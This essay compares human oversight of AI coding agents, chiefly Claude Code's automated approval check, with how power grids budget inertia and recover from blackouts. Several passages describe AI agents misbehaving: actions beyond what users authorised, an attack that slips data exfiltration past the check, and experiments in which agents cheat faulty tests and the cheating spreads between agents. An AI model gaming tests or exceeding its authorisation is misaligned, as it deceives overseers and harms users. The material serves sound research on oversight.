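If the people who approve an action rarely catch anything, an organisation loses little by removing them. Coding agents are a good test of this because they ask for permission constantly and software can record every answer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for its user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, an automated check called auto mode took over these approvals by default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

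The check is a second AI model that judges an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip this check. For most other actions, such as commands to the computer's operating system, the model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders whatever it flagged. It sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations, so those cannot sway its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, a person has to approve actions again.

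### What 1,053 testers approved

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study that compared the automated check with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

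The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers caught six that auto mode let through. The remaining figures can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
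| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they did worse where a second opinion would have been more useful. Some dangerous commands probably looked more innocent than others to both people and the software.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been more willing to approve commands from the start.

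Records of real use are consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when there is something substantial to judge, although a rejection may just mean that they want something different. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions, with people making roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

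Many users had already removed the approval step. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

A survey from outside the company supports the idea that people pay less attention to actions than to finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents.

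### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

The testers were also doing paid tasks in a test environment, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer who might delete a colleague's work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The 13.6% is probably a fair estimate for someone clicking through prompts on work they do not care about, but a poor one for an engineer working on a live payment system.

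Catch rates can also mislead when reported without false-alarm rates, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones, so it did not get its results by blocking everything. But in the same round of tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had done more than its user wanted. Those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught some of the actions the check missed.

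Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users choose their mode, so if they approve by hand when the work is risky, manual sessions will contain more harm even if the approvals help.

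None of these limits seems large enough to reverse the main result. For every 100 dangerous commands in the tester study, about 86 got past the people and 11 got past the check. An agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before the same number got through, but among business customers, people who use auto mode complete only about 25% more code changes. The prompts could also have helped by slowing the agent down, which the study did not measure, but a prompt that someone dismisses at a glance adds little delay.

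Routine permission prompts, then, provided very little protection. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers wrote that for someone who reads every request carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

### From approving actions to interrupting them

People who stop approving individual actions can still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users step in more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

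The company interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Most interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

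Interrupting an agent also requires much faster reactions than approving its actions. An agent that asks for approval waits for an answer, but when it runs freely, the user's time to react depends on how quickly it acts. In the February study the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The later study of 400,000 sessions found that one prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If ten actions fill 45 seconds, each takes 4.5 seconds, slightly less than the 5.3 seconds in the grid example with 200 GW-s of inertia. In that time a person would have to read the action, see what is wrong with it and stop the agent. Long turns are hard to supervise because they require sustained attention. By January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long to catch one bad command.

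Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that the developers they studied rarely monitored agents in real time and mostly reviewed the work afterwards. Stepping in did not always help, and one participant complained that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track". *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to the result after about 46% of prompts.

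The rate of objections was about the same however much of the code the agent had written, but the rate of new security flaws was not. An automated scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where users left the coding to the agent, 0.15 where people and agents shared it and 0.12 where people worked alone. The sessions differed in other ways too, but frequent objections did not guarantee safe code.

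Unlike approval, interruption and later review come after an error has taken effect. The error does no lasting harm if someone can undo the action. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At ten actions per prompt, that would mean about one irreversible action every dozen prompts, although the two figures come from different products. For those actions, an approval step is far more useful than a chance to interrupt. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has written that current institutions rest on assumptions about "the sufficiency of oversight at human speed". Those assumptions are safer when agents have to wait for human approval.

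### Reviews in which people did better

Some human reviewers catch many problems that automated checks miss. The research group METR (2026) asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

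That estimate allows for the reviewers' inconsistency. METR also gave them changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work as a human contributor would. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's models, but it shows that expert reviewers found faults in code that a fast automated check had passed.

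Many software projects now contain instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave there. These files are a harder case for automation because no automated test can establish whether an instruction is sensible or out of date. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 2,870 proposed changes to such files. In 139 cases, both people and AI tools had reviewed an AI-written file, and in 109 of them (78%) a person raised a valid concern that the AI had missed.

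They then gave three AI review tools full access to the projects and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns each one found. The best found 3.9% and the worst 1.3%. This test favours people, because it counts only problems that people had noticed. The concerns were mostly not trivial, though. Where the outcome was on record, authors had acted on 71% of those that all three tools missed.

But more than 70% of the 2,870 changes received no substantive review. Many were part of a larger change, and the reviewers looked only at the code. An organisation that replaced this human review with an AI tool would sometimes lose excellent judgement, but in most cases it would lose nothing.

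In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

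Both rates are well above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, though the kinds of error differed. These participants had to deliver working code, whereas the dangerous command interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were doing something else. Skill also seemed to matter, since self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%.

The participants usually did not realize when they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence on 43 of the tasks where they missed one, and in 34 of those they chose four or five out of five. Their alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. This second result is tentative because it comes from only six people, but it matches the testers' decline over a long run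 of harmless prompts.

Speeding up human review may not make it more accurate. One user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors sooner and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

These studies suggest that human oversight helps most when a knowledgeable person makes a few substantial decisions and has time for each. Reviews of important code changes, such as those Amazon added after its outages, can meet these conditions. Because a stream of small prompts doesn't meet them, removing such prompts is a poor model for removing more substantial reviews.

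### When every copy of a check misses the same error

Identical copies of a program tend to fail together, as generators with the same settings did in all three blackouts. A higher average catch rate can hide this new risk.

Suppose somebody sends the same harmful request to 100 companies. The table compares three hypothetical defences, using the miss rates from Anthropic's study. It treats the human reviewers as fully independent and the copies of the check as identical.

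| Defence | Average number of companies harmed | Chance that all 100 are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inattentive reviewers, each missing 86% | 86 | Less than one in a million |
| 100 careful reviewers, each missing 11% | 11 | Practically zero |
| One automated check in 100 copies, missing 11% | 11 | 11% |

On average, the shared check does far better than the inattentive reviewers and as well as the careful ones, but its worst case is much worse than that of the careful reviewers. Usually no company is harmed, but about one request in nine gets through at all of them at once. That matters if the companies rely on the same outside help to recover, or if damage at one spreads to the next.

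Real checks and people fall between these extremes. Auto mode applies the same fixed instructions to every action, but each organisation can add its own rules and specify which systems it trusts, and the verdict also depends on what the user has asked for. Still, most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined had a common cause. Auto mode detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake can affect anyone who phrases a request loosely, and the engineers had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

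People's errors are not independent either, because everyone gets tired and a plausible lie can fool most people. The tester study suggests that people and software also miss some of the same kinds of errors.

Using checks from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues tested three AI tools, which ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Together, the tools found 6.9% of the concerns that humans raised, compared with 3.9% for the best single tool. None of them caught any of the 38 cases in which an instruction file mentioned something that did not exist in the project.

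A shared check has an advantage over separate reviewers because a single repair reaches every copy. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the check then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. South Australia's wind farms benefited in the same way when a software change raised their limit on voltage dips. But somebody has to find the fault first, and attackers can search for it too. Willison describes a harmless-looking instruction to download a package that secretly sends out private data, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

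### Cheating that spreads between agents

The errors discussed so far occur separately, but errors can also spread among the agents being checked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the bad test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

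When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' code and whether the automated tests had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the decision lowered this to 68%.

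Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. After the first round 11% of the agents were cheating, and three rounds later 30% were. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Part of that gap may exist because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would make agents more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who cheated.

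Nearly all of this comes from one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The 94% describes agents doing work rather than checking other agents' work, so it is not a failure rate for automated checks. Auto mode does not consult a record of what it allowed for other users, so one miss should not lead its other copies to repeat the mistake. Within a single session, though, one miss can lead to another. Anthropic's engineers found that auto mode sometimes treated an earlier approval as permission for a later action.

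The faulty test in the experiments was an automated check that every agent shared. Because one value in it was wrong, it rejected all the correct work and accepted only cheats, and accepting them encouraged other agents to cheat. Even describing the check had an effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated before seeing any other agent do so.

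In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a far higher catch rate than auto mode's. This did not fully solve the problem, because the rejected code stayed in the shared record. Of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated. In the earlier equation for growth and delay, such contagion raises *a*, the rate at which a deviation reinforces itself, so a correction strong enough for isolated errors may be too weak when errors spread.

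Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least early on. In the large networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record carried no label, but 82% did if the cheat was already labelled as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not seen one. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

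## Measuring the margin and setting a minimum

Where inertia has become scarce, grid operators now estimate how much they have, calculate how much they would need after the largest failure they plan for, and pay to stay above that minimum. An organisation deciding whether it can safely remove a human step could try the same method, but unlike grid operators, it would have no formula for the time available and no fairly short list of what can fail.

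### From an estimate to a minimum

*Assessment of Policy Options for Securing Inertia* (Omont, Lhermet and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes two main ways for operators to estimate inertia. The first is to add up the energy stored in every large machine that is running. This total leaves out customers' motors, which by some estimates provide up to 20% of a grid's inertia, so it errs towards underestimating inertia, which is the safer error. The second is to calculate inertia from the fall in frequency after a real fault, as Dulal and colleagues did for the American grids, but this gives a figure only when a fault has just occurred.

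If inertia is too low, the frequency may change so fast that equipment disconnects, or it may reach the load-shedding threshold before other responses can stop it. Rearranging the formula for the rate of change of frequency gives a minimum for each danger:

minimum E to limit the rate = f₀ × ΔP / (2R)

minimum E to limit the fall = f₀ × ΔP × t / (2D)

R is the fastest rate of frequency change the operator will accept. D is how far the frequency can fall between the level that triggers the fast response and the level at which load shedding starts. t is how long the response takes once triggered. The operator needs the larger of the two minimums.

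The second formula roughly reproduces the 94 GW-s of inertia that Texas needs for its customers' relays to work after a loss of 2.75 GW. If the newer Texas service, which acts at 59.85 Hz within a quarter of a second, covered the whole loss, the formula would give a minimum of only 37.5 GW-s. But the frequency would then fall at 2.2 Hz per second, about the most a generator is expected to survive under European rules. If the rate of fall were limited to 1 Hz per second, Texas would need 82.5 GW-s however fast its response was.

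An operator that expects to fall short can change any of these quantities. It can raise E by switching on more synchronous generators, and NESO has also proposed buying inertia at short notice from machines that generate no power. NESO is adding permanent sources too. *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that in December 2026 NESO agreed contracts for two grid-forming batteries and six synchronous condensers. An operator can lower ΔP by shrinking the largest possible loss. Italy, for example, sometimes restricts imports across its northern border when demand is low and renewable output is high, partly because inertia is low then. Operators can also lower t by buying faster response.

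| Grid | Limits | What they guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 94 GW-s of inertia | A loss of 2.75 GW that outruns customers' relays |
| Ireland (2023) | 1 Hz per second, 23 GW-s of inertia, 75% non-synchronous supply | Any single failure on a list of about 800 |
| Britain | 120 GW-s of inertia, with approval to go to 110 and then 102 | A single failure that takes the frequency below 49.2 Hz |
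| Continental Europe (proposed) | An inertia constant of 2 seconds in each country for half the year | A split of the grid that could black out both parts |

### Ireland's several limits

The Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland share one small grid with a great deal of wind power. *Stability Assessment of Low-Inertia Power Systems* (Hurtado, Jafarian and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by employees of the Irish grid operator, describes the grid's operating limits. No more than 75% of supply may come from non-synchronous sources, meaning wind, solar and imports over direct-current cables. Inertia may not drop below 23 GW-s. At that minimum, the grid could lose about 920 MW at once without its frequency changing faster than the limit of 1 Hz per second.

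The rate limit used to be 0.5 Hz per second, which would have required 46 GW-s for the same loss. Raising the limit to 1 Hz per second took more than a decade. A 2010 study recommended the change, and engineers tested every large conventional generator to see whether it could withstand the faster rate. The operators then ran a trial from June 2020 to May 2023 before making the new limit permanent.

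Every five minutes, software in the control rooms simulates about 800 possible failures from the current state of the grid and warns staff if any would break a limit. Some of its limits are stricter than the rules require, such as 0.9 Hz per second instead of 1 for the rate of change of frequency. In June 2023 it ran 8,594 of these checks, and 418 produced a warning, including 116 for the rate of change of frequency and 160 for voltage.

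Most warnings about frequency falling too fast came when inertia was relatively high. Demand tended to be high at those times, so generators were running near full output and the cables were importing, which meant a single failure could remove more power. A break in the line between the Republic and Northern Ireland could also leave one side short. A national total of inertia would not have revealed either problem, so the operators need the simulations as well as the minimum.

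### Why Britain lowered its minimum

Britain lowered its minimum inertia mainly to save money. According to Ofgem, NESO estimates that lowering it from 140 to 120 GW-s has saved £258 million, and that lowering it to 102 GW-s would save up to £96 million a year. Fast response costs much less than paying generators to run for their inertia.

NESO calculated that under the existing policy the frequency would drop below 49.2 Hz about once in 7.3 years. With the lower minimum and an extra 200 MW of Dynamic Containment, it expects this once in 23 years. On these figures the grid becomes cheaper and safer, but the extra safety comes entirely from the added fast response. The estimates are also hard to follow, because Ofgem's first decision, in December 2025, gave 23 years as the figure for the existing minimum.

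In that first decision, Ofgem refused NESO's proposal. It summarised Bell's review as finding the general approach sound but lacking detailed validation, and told NESO to explain its assumptions and slow its timetable. NESO had planned to make the whole change in five weeks. Under the plan Ofgem approved in May 2026, the minimum first drops to 110 GW-s for at least ten weeks, so that each control-room team works two separate weeks at that level, and then drops to 102 GW-s.

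Before moving on, NESO aims to operate at the lower level for at least 20 half-hour periods, and it has to observe at least one fault that changes the frequency by 0.125 Hz per second or more. With 110 GW-s of inertia, that would take a sudden loss of about 550 MW. If a significant risk appears, the minimum goes back up.

Lower inertia makes NESO more dependent on fast response, and in 2019 some providers delivered less than they had sold. NESO now requires providers of its fastest services to submit measurements taken 20 times a second, and it bases their pay on these measurements. NESO is working on a standard for how providers measure frequency, but none exists yet, so poor equipment could add a delay that the contract does not rule out.

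### Spain was above the proposed minimum

On the day of its blackout, Spain had more inertia than the European guideline recommends. The Spanish operator reported an inertia constant of 2.3 seconds, compared with a European minimum of 2 seconds, according to *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*, an analysis by Lara, Kroposki and colleagues from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. That minimum is a non-binding proposal. ENTSO-E recommends that every country reach it for at least half the year by 2035, and later for 90% of the year.

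Before Spain's grid separated from the rest of Europe's, its frequency never changed faster than 0.13 Hz per second, averaged over half a second, which is about an eighth of what Europe treats as its limit, 1 Hz per second. In January 2025, Spain had also recovered from the sudden loss of a 1 GW nuclear unit when wind was supplying 70% of demand. Lara and colleagues therefore consider low inertia an unlikely cause, as the ENTSO-E panel later did.

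A minimum protects against the failure it was designed for, and Spain's blackout was a different kind. Spain was short of voltage control, which the inertia figure did not show. The quickest thermal plant the operator could have called on to help control the voltage needed 90 minutes to start. Lara and colleagues add that no grid is designed to survive three losses of generation followed by separation from its neighbours.

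### Who should pay for inertia

Continental Europe's grid is so large that the sudden loss of 3 GW, the most it plans for, would not make the frequency change at a rate near the limit of 1 Hz per second, even in the 2050 scenarios that Omont and colleagues modelled. The danger is a split, in which lines fail and one part of the continent abruptly loses its imports. When the grid split in 2006, more than 9 GW had been flowing across the lines that failed. Staying within the limit during splits like those of the past would take up to 299 GW-s of additional inertia in the worst hours of 2030, and the long-term cost could reach €2–4 billion a year. Much of that cost depends on the choice of limit, because accepting 1.5 Hz per second instead of 1 could halve the peak need for additional inertia.

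Omont and colleagues consider three ways for grid operators to obtain the inertia. They can buy it from other companies, build and own the machines themselves, or require new plants to be able to provide it. European rules already favour buying, unless a national regulator grants an exemption. Competition should keep the price down, but a market may fail to deliver enough, and a new synchronous condenser can take three years or more. Owning the machines gives an operator more control, but it may pay for them to run when commercial plants already supply plenty of inertia. Omont and colleagues think countries will probably need a combination. They oppose forcing companies to supply inertia free or at an official price, because some could supply it far more cheaply than others.

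Someone then has to pay. Charging only the generators that supply no inertia would place the cost on those who contribute most directly to the shortage. The study favors charging a broad group of grid users, because this spreads the cost and distorts competition least. The same question arises when a company removes an approval step, since the company saves the reviewers' wages but its customers may bear the cost of any errors.

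### What an organisation could measure

Oversight has no unit equivalent to the gigawatt-second, but an organisation could track several quantities that affect how much harm an error does before somebody stops it.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from error to detection | Plant harmless errors and time how long people take to find them | Ordinary records leave out the errors nobody found |
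| Time to halt the system | Run unannounced drills | Payments or messages already sent carry on regardless |
| Length of unattended runs | Read the software's logs | A long run may reflect a capable agent or an inattentive user |
| Share of irreversible actions | Classify every action | One serious action can matter more than thousands of minor ones |

These measures are more useful together. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute, and people need 30 minutes to notice that it has gone wrong and another five to stop it. The agent takes 350 actions before it is stopped. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share that Anthropic estimated for its public interface, about three cannot be undone. Cutting the detection time to ten minutes would reduce this to about one. If the agent then became three times faster, the number would rise to between three and four.

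As on the grid, the harm depends on speed multiplied by delay. A grid operator knows roughly what a further fall of 0.3 Hz will do, but the harm from three irreversible actions is harder to predict, because they might be three misaddressed emails or three deleted databases.

The available data is also incomplete and easy to misread. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, because they trusted it more, or both. On the public interface, where other companies run their own agents, Anthropic could not link separate requests into one run, so it could not measure how long those agents had worked unattended. It also could not see whether anybody reviewed the results later.

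Averages can hide the cases that matter most, just as average inertia can hide low levels on windy nights. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. An AI model classified these actions, and checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower.

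### Why oversight has no agreed minimum

A grid's limits come largely from its equipment. Generators may disconnect below a known frequency, and relays need a known time to act. Engineers can test both, as Ireland did before it doubled its limit on how fast frequency may change. An organisation would have to find out how many errors its product, customers or finances could absorb before recovery became impractical, and most would be reluctant to test this by experiment. The limit may also change with circumstances. For example, deleting a database does far more harm if last night's backup doesn't work.

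Organisations that use agents also have no agreed "largest loss" to plan for. On a grid, rules partly determine this figure. Britain can plan for a loss of 1.8 GW because it does not allow a single generating unit to be larger. An organisation could set a similar cap through permissions, such as limiting an agent to spending £1,000 a day or changing one system at a time. This is probably the easiest part of the grid operators' method to copy, because it doesn't require estimating how often the agent makes mistakes.

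The cap holds only if failures are separate. If 500 copies of an agent share a fault and each can spend £1,000, the largest loss is £500,000.

Grid operators have not fully solved this either. Omont and colleagues point out that continental Europe has not agreed on which event to plan its inertia for, because nobody can protect against every imaginable split. ENTSO-E's target of 2 seconds for half the year would keep at least one part of the grid within the rate limit in about 98% of the most severe splits it studied, but in most of the splits at least one part would still exceed the limit. ENTSO-E thinks governments, regulators and the industry should decide together how much risk of a blackout to accept. The same applies to the risk from AI agents whose errors could harm people outside the company that runs them.

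### Whether the law should require human steps

Legislators have begun to require human oversight without waiting for a way to measure it. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, makers of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it with a button or something similar.

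Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The article sets no time limit for a person to notice an error or stop a system. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It specifies a human step in one case, when software identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

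The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A limit on capability growth resembles a grid's limit on the rate of change of frequency, and it could preserve time for every kind of oversight. But capability, unlike frequency, has no agreed unit. Regulators would have to choose which tests count, and a model can improve quickly on one and slowly on another.

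Anthropic objects to laws that prescribe how people must supervise agents. In its February 2026 study, it argued that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company gains commercially from fewer interruptions, but its later study of paid testers supports the objection for routine prompts.

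The objection is weaker elsewhere. Most of Anthropic's evidence comes from software, where people can test the result before releasing it, and the company acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Friction can also be useful in itself, as Amazon's managers assumed when they introduced their 90-day measures. And being able to intervene is of little use after an irreversible action.

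An inspector would also find it much harder to check whether somebody could have stopped a payment than whether somebody approved it.

Ireland's grid operators use both kinds of rule. The limit on the rate of change of frequency specifies a result, which operators can achieve in any way that works. In 2023 they also required at least seven large conventional generators to be running at all times, much as a law might require a person to approve every payment. These generators supply more than inertia, and the operators were still developing a way to measure one of the other services, system strength. They plan to reduce the minimum from seven generators to three by 2030, when they expect to have a permanent limit for system strength.

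Lawmakers could treat human approval the same way. They could require it for irreversible actions now and later relax the requirement for companies that show, through planted errors and drills, that their staff find the errors and stop the system in time.

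## What can be restored after a collapse

A law that treats irreversible actions differently works only if people can tell which actions those are. Grid engineers can reverse almost any electrical failure, even a complete blackout, although restoring power takes hours and the outage harms people in the meantime. Errors by AI systems range from a software change that an engineer can undo in a minute to leaked medical records that nobody can make private again. The harm from having less time to respond depends on how reversible the error is.

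### Load shedding as a planned sacrifice

Engineers plan load shedding in advance, deciding which customers will lose power first so that nobody has to choose during the fault. *Retrospective and Lessons from a blackout* (2025), from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, describes the order in Portugal. Relays first disconnect the pumps that push water uphill for storage, then large customers that have agreed to be interrupted, and then lower-priority parts of local networks. Stopping the pumps first makes sense because they can do the same work a few hours later.

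On 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France disabled power lines, and Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid. The frequency fell to 48.65 Hz, but load shedding stopped the fall and prevented a blackout by disconnecting some customers.

In April 2025, load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the collapse either.

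An organisation can plan a similar sacrifice. A bank might decide that if disputed payments triple within an hour, its software will hold all large transfers until a person reviews them. The delay would inconvenience many honest customers, but the money would still be there. As on the grid, this works only if the sacrifice addresses the fault, and holding transfers would not stop a program from leaking customers' addresses.

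### How a black start works

Most power stations can't restart by themselves after a total blackout, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. A black start rebuilds the grid from a few plants that can start without outside power:

1. A battery or small diesel generator powers the plant's controls, and the plant begins to generate. Hydro plants are well suited to this because they need little power to let water into their turbines.
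2. The plant energises a nearby line and substation, which form a small electrical island. A long line with few customers would push the voltage up.
3. Operators connect customers in small blocks. In Portugal the blocks were about 5 MW at first, then 10 MW and 30 MW.
4. The island supplies other plants with the power they need to start. Each synchronous generator that joins adds inertia as well as output, so the next block can be larger.
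5. Operators connect the island to other islands or to a neighbouring grid. They first match the frequency, the voltage and the timing of the two voltage waves, because joining waves that are out of step can damage equipment.

The blocks have to be small because a new island has very little inertia. Suppose its only plant stores 0.5 GW-s. By the formula for the rate of change of frequency, connecting 5 MW of customers makes the frequency fall at 0.25 Hz per second until the plant raises its output. Connecting 30 MW makes it fall at 1.5 Hz per second, above the usual European limit of 1 Hz per second. With six such plants on the island, connecting 30 MW would make the frequency fall at only 0.25 Hz per second.

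Batteries can also start a grid, but only through grid-forming inverters, because ordinary inverters need an existing voltage wave to follow. According to *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids* (2025), the inverter must start from its own supply, reconnect customers without exceeding its limits and hold the voltage steady while other equipment connects. It may raise the voltage gradually to avoid a surge of current.

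### How Spain and Portugal restored power

About 55 million people lost power in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Spain began its recovery with electricity from France and Morocco and later added black starts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Portugal began with black starts at two plants, Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, and later received help from Spain.

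| Time | Stage of the recovery |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Total blackout |
| 12:43 | First Spanish substation live, with power from France |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 18:36 | First power from Spain reaches Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid fully restored |
| 04:00 | All Spanish transmission substations live |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored |
| 14:36 | Spanish operator ends the state of emergency |

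The usual figures of 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain refer to the transmission grids. Some Spanish customers waited longer, and one local network company reported full restoration only at 12:55 the next day, according to the Spanish government's 2025 report. The 12:43 and 07:00 entries come from Red Eléctrica (2025), and the count of islands comes from Power Peak Digest.

Black starts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia did not hold, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The Spanish government found that several plants required to provide black start could not do so stably. Some network companies could not operate their switches remotely even after power had returned to the substation, and had to send crews. Telephone links also failed. In Portugal, some of the first power islands collapsed again.

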